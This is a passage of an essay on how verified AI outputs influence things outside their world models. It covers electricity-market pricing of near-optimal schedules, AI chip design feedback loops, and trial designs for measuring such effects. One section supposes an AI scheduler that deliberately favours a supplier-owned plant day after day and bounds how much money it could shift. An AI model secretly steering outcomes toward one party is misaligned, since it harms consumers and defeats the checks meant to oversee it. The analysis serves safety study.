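In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who work on assurance for critical systems such as aircraft controls, would put operators in the world model from the start. They count the people a system interacts with as part of its environment. They warn that drawing the boundary around the equipment alone is a cause of failure in complex systems, and that engineers also need to consider how people adapt to a system and use it in unintended ways. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds that complex systems often fail because parts that each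 work as required interact in unexpected ways.

Their experience of aviation suggests that the proof may be the smallest concern. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to mistakes in earlier work, especially in checking that those requirements covered all the hazards. They also criticize the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for including only three of the eight steps that critical-systems engineers normally follow. One of the missing steps is hazard analysis, in which engineers would ask what happens if an operator ignores a recommendation.

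One reply is that operators are much easier to model than the public. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves note that many critical systems are designed for trained operators. Written procedures narrow the range of likely behavior further, and households have nothing comparable for deciding when to run the washing machine. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that crews abandon a landing if they receive an advisory to climb while the plane is configured to land. IATA also tells them when to notify air traffic control and which altitude to return to afterward.

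The pilot data partly support this reply. Londner and Moss could use five facts about an encounter to estimate probabilities of compliance that ranged from 4% to nearly 100%. So trained people can be quite predictable, but sometimes the prediction is that they won't comply. When planes were approaching parallel runways and the advisory called for them to reverse their vertical motion, only 7% of pilots responded. Almost all of those advisories were instructions to climb, which would normally have meant abandoning the landing.

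This predictability is useful for a specification about the probability of harm, because engineers can include the chance that an operator refuses. It helps less with a sound overapproximation, which has to allow refusal even if only one operator in a hundred refuses. Procedures give engineers a sensible first guess at the delay limit, but they should check it against the slowest responses on record. In Ohio in 2003, for example, an hour was not enough for a response that the procedure limited to 30 minutes.

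## Payments and prices in electricity markets

In many electricity markets, the schedule also determines prices, and therefore what consumers pay and what plant owners earn. Grid models usually omit this effect, which occurs even if operators carry out the schedule exactly as the proof assumes. Two schedules with almost the same cost can lead to very different payments. The effect is unusually easy to study, because researchers can calculate the payments for any schedule from the market's rules.

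### How a schedule sets prices

In US wholesale markets, plant owners submit offers listing what they charge to start each plant and to produce each megawatt-hour (MWh). The grid operator uses the offers to find a cheap schedule. The price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour from the plants that are running, and every plant receives that price. The price doesn't include start-up costs, so some plants would lose money by following the schedule. The operator covers their losses with make-whole payments, which consumers also pay for.

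In this invented example, demand is 150 megawatts for one hour. Plant A supplies its maximum of 100 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The other 50 megawatts can come from plant B, which charges $30 per MWh plus $1,000 to start, or from plant C, which charges $50 per MWh plus $5 to start. B and C can each produce up to 60 megawatts, so whichever one is running would supply one more MWh if it were needed, and that plant sets the price.

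| | A and B run | A and C run |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $4,500 | $4,505 |
| Price per MWh | $30 | $50 |
| A's profit | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Make-whole payment to B or C | $1,000 | $5 |
| Consumers' bill | $5,500 | $7,505 |

The costs differ by 0.11%, which is about the gap that operators commonly tolerate. But using C instead of B triples A's profit and adds $2,005 to consumers' bill, although A produces the same amount either way. (B and C break even whether or not they run.)

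A specification about voltages and plant limits would accept both schedules. The choice effect on whether consumers pay more than $6,000 is therefore 100 percentage points. If a scheduling system chose C for one such hour every day, consumers would pay about $730,000 more over a year, while the cost of producing the power would rise by only $1,825.

### Near-optimal schedules in New England

In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008) tested this on real offers from 276 plants in New England. They used an older scheduling method, Lagrangian relaxation, to produce eleven schedules for one day. These cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the cheapest schedule. For each schedule, they calculated every plant's surplus, which is its revenue minus its offered costs.

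Before make-whole payments, between 109 and 141 plants had a different surplus than under the cheapest schedule. Schedules with smaller cost gaps didn't reliably affect fewer plants. The schedule with a gap of 1.21% affected 141 plants, while the one with a gap of 1.82% affected 128.

Make-whole payments reduced the differences, because a plant that needs one breaks even whether or not it runs. But in each of the eleven schedules, at least one plant's surplus changed by more than $23,000 in a single day. The total paid to plants was $284,000 to $436,000 higher than under the cheapest schedule, although production costs were only $43,000 to $147,000 higher.

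Operators have since moved to mixed-integer solvers, which find better schedules but usually stop before reaching the cheapest one. In a simplified model of New England, stopping early hardly changed the plants' surpluses once make-whole payments were included. In the region's complete model, schedules closer to the cheapest did not always bring surpluses closer to those under the cheapest schedule. The solver found 38 other schedules before it reached the cheapest. With the 17th, which was 0.13% from the cheapest, surpluses differed by an average of $0.04 per MWh. The next four schedules were all closer, but their average differences were at least four times as large. With the 34th, which was 0.001% from the cheapest, the average difference was $0.26 per MWh.

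So a tighter tolerance isn't a reliable fix. The price depends on which plant would supply the next megawatt-hour, and swapping one plant for another can shift the price abruptly even if the total cost barely changes.

The differences don't always cancel out over a year. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, simulated a full year in New England with four cost tolerances, from 1% down to zero. The software scheduled 105 plants identically under all four tolerances, though 25 of those never ran. But one plant's annual surplus ranged from $7.3 million to $13.9 million, depending on the tolerance. Another plant's surplus was $234,000 lower on a single day, even though it produced almost the same amount, because the price in one afternoon hour was $60 instead of $502.

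These results are illustrative because the simulation used one day's offers for the whole year, but there are good reasons to think the differences wouldn't cancel out. Plants that run one day are more likely to run the next. *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment* (Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018) adds that the software is deterministic, so it will probably favor the same plants on days with similar conditions.

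### A pricing rule that limits the redistribution

Both New England studies priced power in the standard way. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment*, a later study from Argonne and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, examined owners' revenues under several pricing schemes. Eldridge and colleagues proved that some pricing rules limit how much the choice of schedule can change payments, and found no such limit for others.

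The standard rule takes the on-off decisions in the schedule as fixed and calculates prices from them. A relaxed rule ignores those decisions and calculates prices as if every plant could be partly on, so that a plant could be half on for half its start-up cost. The real schedule still switches plants fully on or off. Because the relaxed rule doesn't use the schedule, its prices are the same whichever schedule the operator chooses.

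At full output, B costs $30 + $1,000/60 = $46.67 per MWh, and C costs $50.08. The relaxed calculation therefore takes the last 50 megawatts from B and sets the price at $46.67, even if the real schedule uses C. A earns $2,667 either way, while consumers pay $7,167 if B runs and $7,172 if C runs.

To measure the redistribution, Eldridge and colleagues add up the absolute changes in consumers' bill and in every plant's profit. Switching from B to C gives $2,005 + $2,000 = $4,005 under the standard rule, and $5 under the relaxed one. If the same prices apply to both schedules, the redistribution Δ satisfies

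Δ ≤ 2(z − z*) + 4(z* − L),

where z is the cost of the schedule used, z* is the cost of the cheapest schedule, and L is a lower bound on cost that follows from the prices. In the example, L is the cost of the relaxed solution, $4,333, so Δ can be at most 2 × $5 + 4 × $167, or about $677.

The proof uses the most each plant could earn at the given prices if it chose its own schedule. That maximum doesn't depend on the operator's choice. If the market paid every plant enough to reach its maximum, no plant's profit would change between schedules, and consumers' bill would change by exactly z − z*. Make-whole payments only cover losses, so plants can fall short of their maximum. Their shortfalls add up to at most z − L under the schedule used and z* − L under the cheapest one, so the changes in profit can't exceed the sum of these amounts. A similar argument gives the same limit for consumers'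 bill, and adding the two limits gives the bound.

An operator can use this result without knowing the cheapest schedule. A slightly looser version needs only the cost of the chosen schedule and two lower bounds that the scheduling and pricing software can calculate.

Eldridge and colleagues then compared four pricing rules on near-optimal schedules for a 96-plant test system and for cases based on PJM, a large US grid. The table gives the average redistribution as a percentage of the cost of producing the power.

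| Pricing rule | 96-plant system | PJM cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Relaxed for scheduled plants only | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Relaxed for all plants, loose version | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| Relaxed for all plants, tight version | 0.12% | 0.01% |

The tight version stays closer to what plants can do, which makes L higher and the bound smaller. When the relaxation covers only scheduled plants, prices still depend on the schedule, so the proof doesn't apply.

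*Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018), an earlier version of this work, compared 100 schedules for a PJM-based case that cost about $29.5 million each. Their costs differed by at most $28,000. Under the standard rule, consumers' payments for energy ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million, a difference more than 270 times as large. Under the relaxed rule, these payments were $53.7 million with every schedule.

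### Changing the market instead of the model

The average redistribution was about 80 times smaller under the tight rule than under the standard one. This reduction didn't require a better proof, a narrower specification or new scheduling software. The same schedules would pass verification, and the grid model could still omit money entirely.

The size of an omitted effect can therefore depend as much on the institution in which the output is used as on the equipment. If a single utility owns all the plants, as many did before electricity markets existed, a near-optimal schedule raises its costs only slightly. In a market with the standard rule, the same schedule can move millions of dollars between companies and their customers. Anyone claiming that power scheduling has negligible influence outside the model should specify which market they mean.

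The relaxed rule can also raise what consumers pay. In the example, their payment with B running rises from $5,500 to $7,167. The choice effect on whether they pay more than $6,000 falls from 100 percentage points to zero, but only because they now pay more than that in both cases. The increase was much smaller in the PJM-based case, where energy payments were about 1.2% above the average under the standard rule.

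Relaxed prices can also give a plant an incentive to produce more than its schedule allows, so the operator may need penalties or additional payments. *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Pricing Static Voltage Stability Services* (2026) reports that one plant could lose a small amount of money under a relaxed rule, so the rule alone can't guarantee that every plant recovers its costs. Stable payments also don't remove other side effects, since which plant runs still matters to the crews and neighbors of B and C.

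Calculating suitable prices used to be a serious obstacle. *An Extended Integral Unit Commitment Formulation and an Iterative Algorithm* (2019) reports doing so in about three to four minutes for two cases that omitted transmission limits, both from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. Xiao, Ding and colleagues propose a method that includes the network and solves two linear programs, which are much easier to solve than unit commitment problems. But MISO's pricing rule, as Eldridge and colleagues described it in 2020, let unscheduled plants set prices only in narrow circumstances. It therefore resembled the rule that relaxes only scheduled plants, which has no proven limit.

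*A computationally efficient approach to optimizing offers in centrally committed electricity markets* (Jiang and Sioshansi, 2024) explains that operators normally leave make-whole payments out of the cost they minimize when scheduling. Including them would make the operator behave like a dominant buyer that distorts the market to pay less. It could also increase what consumers pay. With make-whole payments added to production costs, the schedule with B would total $5,500 and the one with C $4,510, so the operator would choose C and consumers would pay $2,005 more.

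Sioshansi and Tignor suggest letting owners, rather than the central scheduler, decide when to run their plants, as is common in Europe. In Jiang and Sioshansi's examples, this could make production more expensive.

### Whether redistribution is harm

Consumers' loss is almost entirely the owners' gain, so one could say that choosing C wastes only $5. Sioshansi and colleagues point out that if demand is fixed, wrong prices move money but don't waste any resources. (The extra production cost of a worse schedule is a real loss, but usually a small one.)

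That reasoning adds everyone's gains and losses together. Dalrymple and colleagues instead define harm relative to a default. If the default is the schedule with B, then choosing C harms consumers, and A's gain doesn't offset that harm. If the default is C, then choosing B harms A's owner. It's hard to see why either side would be entitled to the price that one run of the software happened to produce.

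Existing software already makes such choices arbitrarily, and an AI system that did the same might have a deployment effect near zero on the average bill. But if the company that supplied the system also owned plant A, and the system chose C day after day, most people would call that cheating. It seems reasonable to treat occasional transfers in both directions as a minor problem and a lasting transfer to one party as harm. By that standard, the ordinary software in Sioshansi and Tignor's simulation may already be harming some owners.

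The legal position was unclear when Eldridge and colleagues discussed it in 2018. An owner who would have earned more under a cheaper schedule could argue in court that the operator's decision was arbitrary. Nobody had yet done so, perhaps because owners did not know what they would have earned.

Redistribution also stops being neutral when consumers react to prices, because too high a price discourages them from using power that is worth more to them than it costs to produce. Sioshansi and Tignor simulated consumers who cut their demand by 1% when the price rose by 10%. The choice of schedule then changed demand in individual hours but changed total annual demand by less than 0.25%. The consumers' reactions, which a grid model would normally omit, also reduced the largest difference in the basic energy price from $130 per MWh to $26.

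### How plant owners respond

Owners can react by changing their offers, which are also the cost data for the next schedule, so unmodeled influence can change the model's later inputs. A schedule may be provably close to the cheapest according to the offers and still cost much more than necessary.

Make-whole payments give owners a reason to overstate their costs. If B's owner claimed that starting B cost $1,004 instead of $1,000, the schedule with B would still be the cheapest, and the owner would receive another $4. If B's rival were more expensive than C, the owner could overstate B's costs by more. *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market* (2026) points out that these payments grow with a plant's offer, so even the owner of a plant too small to influence the market price can gain by inflating its offer.

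Eldridge and colleagues cite the bank JP Morgan as an example of how make-whole payments can encourage distorted offers. Its exercise of market power in California led to a $410 million settlement. The case is good evidence that companies exploit payment rules when doing so is profitable, but not that anyone has profited from the choice between near-optimal schedules.

The choice between schedules can itself give plant owners an incentive to offer power below cost. Eldridge and colleagues analyzed this in an example with five identical plants, of which only four run. Under the standard rule, each plant that runs earns $250, and the fifth earns nothing. It doesn't matter which plant stays off if all five have the same owner, but separate owners can each make sure their plant runs by offering its power at zero cost. If all five do this, the market price falls from $25 to $10, and each loses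 $125. In equilibrium, each owner does it with a probability of 83%, so all five do it about 40% of the time, and production then costs 4.5% more than necessary. Under the relaxed rule, plants break even whether they run or not, so their owners have no reason to offer power at zero cost.

In practice, owners often commit their own plants. The 2018 version puts the share at about 41% of offers in PJM and 78% of committed plants in MISO, including cases where owners fix their plants' output. It cautions that many owners may do this because the operators' software represents their plants poorly, so the figures are only weak evidence of strategic behavior.

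Some newer proposals would change the price to remove the need for make-whole payments. *Eliminating Make-Whole Uplifts with a Minimum-Cost Uniform Price Adder* (Norambuena-Guzman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding just enough to the price for every plant to recover its offered costs. *Optimal Uniform Pricing for Multi-Interval Dispatch without Make-Whole Uplifts* (2026) tests a similar rule, which removed a small plant's incentive to inflate its offer, at least within the range tested, but consumers paid more. In Jiang and Sioshansi's examples, however, a large owner had less reason to exercise market power in a market that combined make-whole payments with separate offers for start-up costs than in one where owners schedule their own plants.

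### Which plants investors build

Profits also influence which plants investors build. Sioshansi and Tignor found that the choice of schedule changed surplus most for flexible plants, which can start quickly and run for short periods. On a day with high demand, the software may have to either run a flexible plant for an hour or two or start a slower plant earlier. A flexible plant may run for only a few hours a year, so one such choice can greatly change its annual surplus.

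They suggest that this risk could deter investment in flexible plants, which grids need more of as they add wind and solar power. *Pricing Short-Circuit Current via a Primal-Dual Formulation for Preserving Integrality Constraints* (2025) adds that make-whole and similar payments make it harder for newcomers to judge whether an investment would be profitable. Both arguments are plausible, but neither work measures the size of the effect on investment. The 2018 version by Eldridge and colleagues mentions several simulations in which relaxed prices led to more efficient investment, but warns that the results may depend on the cases chosen.

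If investors did build fewer flexible plants, the effect would take years to appear. The world model would then accurately list the existing plants, but it would not show that earlier schedules had influenced which ones investors built.

### What changes with an AI scheduler

The studies of near-optimal schedules all used conventional optimization methods. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to examine how payments change when an AI system makes the schedule. Research on AI scheduling has concentrated on speed. *Operations Research Meets AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a competition that aims for near-optimal schedules in about one second on a small test system, where standard software takes about 100 seconds. Argonne National Laboratory reports an AI method that solves the scheduling problem about 12 times faster, and MISO has tested an early version.

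The choice effect carries over directly, because payments depend on the schedule and the pricing rule, not on what produced the schedule. The deployment effect is harder to predict. Faster software might find the cheapest schedule more often, leaving less room for arbitrary differences. But a system trained on past schedules might learn to favor the plants that ran before, and so benefit the same owners more consistently than current software does.

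The bound under relaxed pricing would still apply, since its proof assumes nothing about how the schedule was found. In the 96-plant tests, the average gap between the schedules' cost and the tight relaxed solution was 0.28%. With a cost tolerance of 0.1%, the looser version of the bound gives roughly

2 × 0.1% + 4 × 0.28% ≈ 1.3%

of the production cost. That is about ten times the average redistribution among the schedules that ordinary software found, so a system that deliberately favored one owner might move more money than those tests suggest. But it couldn't exceed the limit on any day without failing the cost check, whatever its aims.

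## Companies, regulators and other institutions that act on verified outputs

Even if a market limits how much the choice of schedule can change payments, organizations still respond to the availability of verified outputs. If a machine can produce a checked chip layout in an afternoon, a company may employ fewer layout engineers or design more chips. It would probably make the same decision whichever passing layout the machine produced.

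This is a deployment effect, so a uniqueness proof or a random choice among the passing layouts wouldn't reduce it. A better model of the silicon might even increase it, because the company would have more reason to rely on the layouts.

### From a circuit to more AI development

In chip design, such an effect can extend to other AI systems. Google now calls the layout system of Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues AlphaChip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it produces layouts in hours that would take people weeks or months. Google has used these layouts in successive generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip built for AI, and AlphaChip has laid out more of the chip each time. Google's Gemini models run on TPUs.

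Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes programs, scores them with automatic tests and builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a TPU's circuit description, removing unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices. The rewrite had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google then included it in an upcoming TPU. This comes close to a verified output with a very narrow specification, which is that the new circuit must compute the same results as the old one. Google's announcement doesn't make clear whether the check was a full proof. The specification doesn't cover Google's reason for the change, which was to make AI computing more efficient.

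Neither this announcement nor its 2026 successor gives a figure for what the circuit saves, but there are figures for two other AlphaEvolve results. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one operation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up had a small effect on the total. If Google used all the time it saved for more training, it could do about 1% more on the same machines.

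Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so some of the gain returns to the system that found it. Suppose each 1% gain in computing leads, through better AI design tools, to a further gain of g × 1% in the next round. The total is then

1% × (1 + g + g² + …) = 1% / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. With g at 0.1, the original 1% becomes 1.11%. With g at 0.9, it becomes 10%. If g is 1 or more, the gains keep adding up until something else, such as factory capacity, stops them. Google's figures don't tell us g, and the size of the whole chain depends on it.

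AlphaChip's deployment effect is only the difference between the TPU layouts it produced and those Google's engineers would have produced without it, more slowly and with somewhat longer wires. For a single circuit that difference is probably tiny. But the improvements accumulate, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies", reports that the AlphaEvolve agent is now a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs.

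People disagree about whether faster AI development is harmful. It is still relevant to safety, since ARIA changed the direction of Safeguarded AI partly because AI was advancing faster than expected.

### Shorter design cycles and smaller teams

Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry, reports that AI is cutting chip design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. OpenAI took its first chip, Jalapeño, from design to production in nine months with help from its own models, and plans to deploy it at gigawatt scale. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so decisions about AI chips eventually affect the demand that power schedules have to meet.

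Ricursive Intelligence, which the AlphaChip team founded, is worth $4 billion according to Huxiu. Its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announces a language model that cost $32 million to develop. A variant of the model powers the company's chip design platform, and the stated aim is to begin "closing the loop between models and the hardware that fuels them". Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* describes the founders' vision as AI that designs more powerful chips more quickly, and so accelerates AI itself. This acceleration is the purpose of the business, and a proof about a chip layout does not cover it.

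Small teams can now do work that used to require large ones. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that the checks covered more than 95% of the code and functions in every module, and that the company also used a formal verification engine. This coverage is thorough, but it doesn't prove how the chip will behave in every possible case. Redwood currently runs on a reconfigurable chip, and AI models running on it have already found improvements to its design.

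AI's effect on chip design jobs is not obvious. Huxiu puts the field's labor cost at more than $80 billion a year, but also reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies have trouble recruiting engineers who know the advanced design software, so AI may mostly fill vacancies at first.

Dependence could become a bigger problem. Huxiu expects AI design tools to become expensive to replace once they are part of a customer's workflow. After some years, a company may no longer have engineers who could do the work without them. It could then no longer fall back on existing practice, which is the baseline for the deployment effect. Grid operators face the same risk, because the old scheduling method is a useful backup only while somebody maintains it.

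AlphaEvolve's work on power grids shows how budget decisions could lead to this. The agent improved a neural network that solves the AC optimal power flow problem, which involves setting plants' output while respecting the physics of alternating current. The share of cases in which the network found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%, and only the rest need costly extra processing. A utility could reasonably spend less on that processing, but it would still need the software and people to do it, and these are harder to justify in a budget when they are idle most of the time.

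### A perfect check and a broken community

Some hobbyists rebuild the source code of old video games from the finished programs. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, from gambiconf, explains that in matching decompilation the new source code must compile to machine code that is byte-for-byte identical to the original. A computer can check this with certainty, so the task is closer to a narrow domain with verified outputs than most engineering is. It also involves no physical equipment that people could misunderstand.

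Decompiling a game used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev tracked their progress until October 2026, when its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that it was shutting down because AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports Encounter's reasons. People were taking volunteers' unfinished projects and having AI complete them elsewhere, making little effort to contribute to the originals. Encounter also said that the site's progress bars had motivated volunteers because every fraction of a percent took work, and that they became "a hollow numbers game" once AI could do that work. The percentages could still be accurate, but they no longer measured how much effort people had put in.

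Some of the damage came from outputs that would have failed the check. Encounter complained of opportunists who rushed out barely functional versions of games while volunteers were still working on the code. The check also leaves room for choice, because many different source texts compile to the same bytes. According to a description on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, a good match should also look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written. A stricter specification could include that requirement, but it probably wouldn't have saved the community, which had formed around work that was too hard to do alone.

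The stakes were also small. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026) reports that decomp.dev disabled its public index but will keep records of existing projects. A hobby site is more fragile than a utility or a regulator, so the case is weak evidence of how large the effects on those institutions would be. It does show that deploying AI outputs can have a large effect even when the check on them is nearly perfect.

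### Patching under pressure

AI also finds security flaws in software, and this has changed how organizations install updates. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls waiting to install patches until others had discovered whether they broke anything, first as chief information officer of Chicago and later as chief technology officer of a hedge fund. Goldstein thinks waiting is now too risky, since attackers recently exploited flaws in widely used website software within days. The number of flaws to patch has also grown, and Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in November 2026.

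Waiting to install a patch worked only because other organizations installed it first. If every organization installs a bad patch on the same day, their systems fail together, much like solar inverters that share a threshold. More patches also mean more chances of failure, even if each one correctly closes the flaw it was written for. Suppose each patch has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage (an invented figure). An organization that installs 10 a month has about a 1% chance of at least one outage that month, and one that installs 100 has about a 9.5% chance.

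On 17 November 2026, an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed this to patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes Clayton as saying that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which could well include patching.

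The evidence about other outages that month is weaker. Microsoft traced its own to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and denied that AI was the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative James Walkinshaw linked the outages to the rush to patch. Clayton agreed that patching had sped up but testified that the incidents were unrelated to one another.

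Patching is less like a narrow domain with verified outputs than rebuilding games is. Testers can confirm that a flaw is real by exploiting it, and that a patch closes it, but they usually can't prove that everything else will restart afterwards. Better proofs about patches would help with that, but they would not remove the pressure to install patches immediately, because that pressure starts with a correct report of a real flaw.

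The outages may also be worth accepting. Representative Jim Himes called the pace of patching "vital", even if it causes more disruptions. If attackers would soon have found the same flaws with their own AI, the alternative to an occasional outage is a break-in, so the deployment effect on security could be good overall.

How well organizations cope depends partly on budgets they set long before. Goldstein complains that companies reward technology chiefs for adopting AI, while dashboards don't show any return on stability spending. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade aging systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. Walkinshaw pointed out that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had lost staff and money while attacks were rising. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, replied that new technology let CISA fulfill its mission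 despite the cuts, but he didn't name the technology.

### Whether a safety proof must answer for these effects

One view is that any useful tool has effects like these, and that existing labor laws, competition authorities and utility regulators should handle them. Spreadsheets changed the work of accounting departments, but nobody expects a proof about a spreadsheet's arithmetic to cover that change. If a proof about a chip's timing also had to cover hiring, engineers could never complete it, and they would have to make political decisions they were not elected to make.

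The opposing view is that anyone who cites a guarantee as the reason for deploying a system has to show that it covers the consequences of deployment or find other evidence about them. Suppose a utility argues that it can halve the night shift in its control room because its schedules are proved safe. The proof may concern only voltages and plant limits, but the utility is using it to justify a staffing decision.

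The two views seem compatible, since the proof can stay narrow as long as the decision to deploy rests on a broader argument that also considers staffing, fallbacks and downstream organizations. The danger is that people mistake the proof for that broader argument. Comparing verified AI to a spreadsheet is also less convincing when the guarantee is meant to replace human checks, as Ammann hopes it sometimes will.

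However, the governance view doesn't support the claim that unmodeled influence is negligible, because an effect that needs a regulator is presumably large enough to matter. Making someone else responsible for the effect reduces r, the risk of harm by omitted routes, only if they act in time.

ARIA doesn't treat the matter as settled either. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann lists institutional effects among the open challenges for the work area on sociotechnical integration (TA1.4). One question is whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing the channels people use to keep them aligned with human interests. Another is how to mitigate the downsides instead of leaving them "as externalities", or harms to outsiders.

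TA1.4 also covers how the people affected could help decide which risks and trade-offs a specification accepts. This would partly address the opposing view, because residents or control-room staff could ask for limits on noise or overtime. But a specification for schedules restricts only the schedules, so it can cap the overtime in each one without affecting whether the utility cuts the night shift.

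Ammann also wants proofs to be portable, so that a regulator could accept a vendor's safety case or one team could build on another's verified component. The regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof is about the vendor's system, not a different one. Solving this problem would make verified outputs more useful and probably increase their deployment effects. If thirty regulators accept the same certificate, thirty utilities may adopt the same system, with the same omissions in its world model.

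Ammann also expects some of the programme's benefits to come from its influence on institutions. The thesis expresses the hope that successful demonstrations will change what experts in AI safety, governance and standards believe is achievable, and therefore what others attempt. If a few verified systems can influence institutions that much, their unintended effects on institutions are hard to dismiss as negligible.

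## What measurements could show how large the influence is

Most evidence on unmodeled influence so far is indirect. Researchers could measure the effects of verified outputs directly, but each method captures only part of them.

### Picking verified schedules by coin toss

Suppose a grid operator wants to know whether the choice between schedules that pass verification affects plant overtime, which the world model omits. The operator can't tell from past records, because a cold spell changes the schedule and also makes crews work longer.

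To avoid the problem, a program can toss a coin each day to decide between two rules for picking a schedule from those that pass verification. One rule selects for schedules that start few plants, and the other for schedules that start many. The weather can't influence the coin, so over many days it affects the two groups of days about equally. Any clear difference in overtime between the groups is probably due to the rules.

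This comparison estimates the part of the choice effect that depends on which of the two rules the operator uses. If the coin flip instead determines whether the operator uses the AI system or the existing scheduling method, the same comparison estimates the part of the deployment effect that appears within a day.

Each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

days, where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations of the daily figure. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, n is about 1,570, so the trial takes 8.6 years on one grid. For a difference of 0.5, n is only 63, and four months are enough.

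A difference of 0.1 standard deviations may still matter to people. If overtime across the grid has a standard deviation of 200 hours a day (an invented figure), that difference is 20 hours a day, or 7,300 hours a year.

Researchers don't know in advance which omitted variable to watch, so they would probably watch several. With 20 independent variables, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each variable at the 0.25% level corrects for this but raises the required n to almost 3,000.

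The trial needn't cost much for schedules, since current software already picks more or less arbitrarily among those within its cost tolerance. It would be much more expensive for chips, because even a million chips made from one layout count as a single draw, and every further draw needs a new set of masks.

### Switching back and forth

A grid can follow only one schedule at a time, so the operator has to switch the whole grid back and forth between the two policies. Statisticians call this design a switchback. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces it to studies from 1938 and 1941 that alternated the diets of dairy cows to measure milk yield. Online marketplaces now use it to compare pricing rules.

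Utilities have run similar trials. Avista, a utility in the northwestern United States, has a program that saves energy by lowering the voltage on local lines by about 2%. From 1 January to 8 April 2014, it turned the reduction on and off on alternate days on a sample of 25 lines. Avista can't observe the equipment in customers' buildings that the savings depend on, but the trial could measure the total effect on demand. In *Conservation Voltage Reduction*, Stern, Higgins and colleagues (2015) estimated that the program saves about 42 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.4% of the demand Avista serves.

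The main difficulty with switchbacks is carryover, meaning that one day's policy still affects the next day's results. Suppose each day on the AI system's schedules adds 10 hours of overtime, 6 that day and 4 the next, when crews finish delayed work. If the operator alternates policies daily, the AI days have 6 extra hours and the other days have the 4 left over from the day before. Researchers then measure a difference of 2 hours per day instead of the 10 that permanent use would add. If the operator alternates weekly and researchers ignore the first day of each week, they measure all 10.

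Hu and Wager call such ignored days a burn-in period. They show that without one, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than the cube root of the trial's length grows, so halving the error takes a trial at least eight times as long. With a well-chosen burn-in period, it takes one somewhat more than four times as long, which is nearly as good as having no carryover. Researchers also need to know how long the carryover lasts, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of trials to find out.

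Longer blocks require a longer experiment, though. If days in the same week have a correlation of 0.5, switching weekly requires 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 times as many days as switching by a daily coin toss, so the 8.6 years become 34. Taking more measurements per day hardly helps. Avista's meters took about 9,400 readings per line in 98 days, but each line had only 98 daily settings. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that a switchback can produce many observations from relatively few independent assignments.

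Plant owners could also spoil the trial by reacting in advance. If they know that next week's schedules will come from the AI system, they may do their repairs this week, and the effects of those repairs would be counted under the wrong policy. Keeping the order of the policies secret would help.

More fundamentally, Hu and Wager assume the effects of past decisions fade quickly, which excludes effects that accumulate or persist. Wear on a plant accumulates, and a utility that has laid off engineers doesn't rehire them each time the experiment switches policies. Both policies then operate with the same worn plants and the same small staff, so a switchback would show little or no difference even if the effect were huge. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) likewise lists significant carryover, high switching costs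 and rapidly changing systems among the reasons not to use this design.

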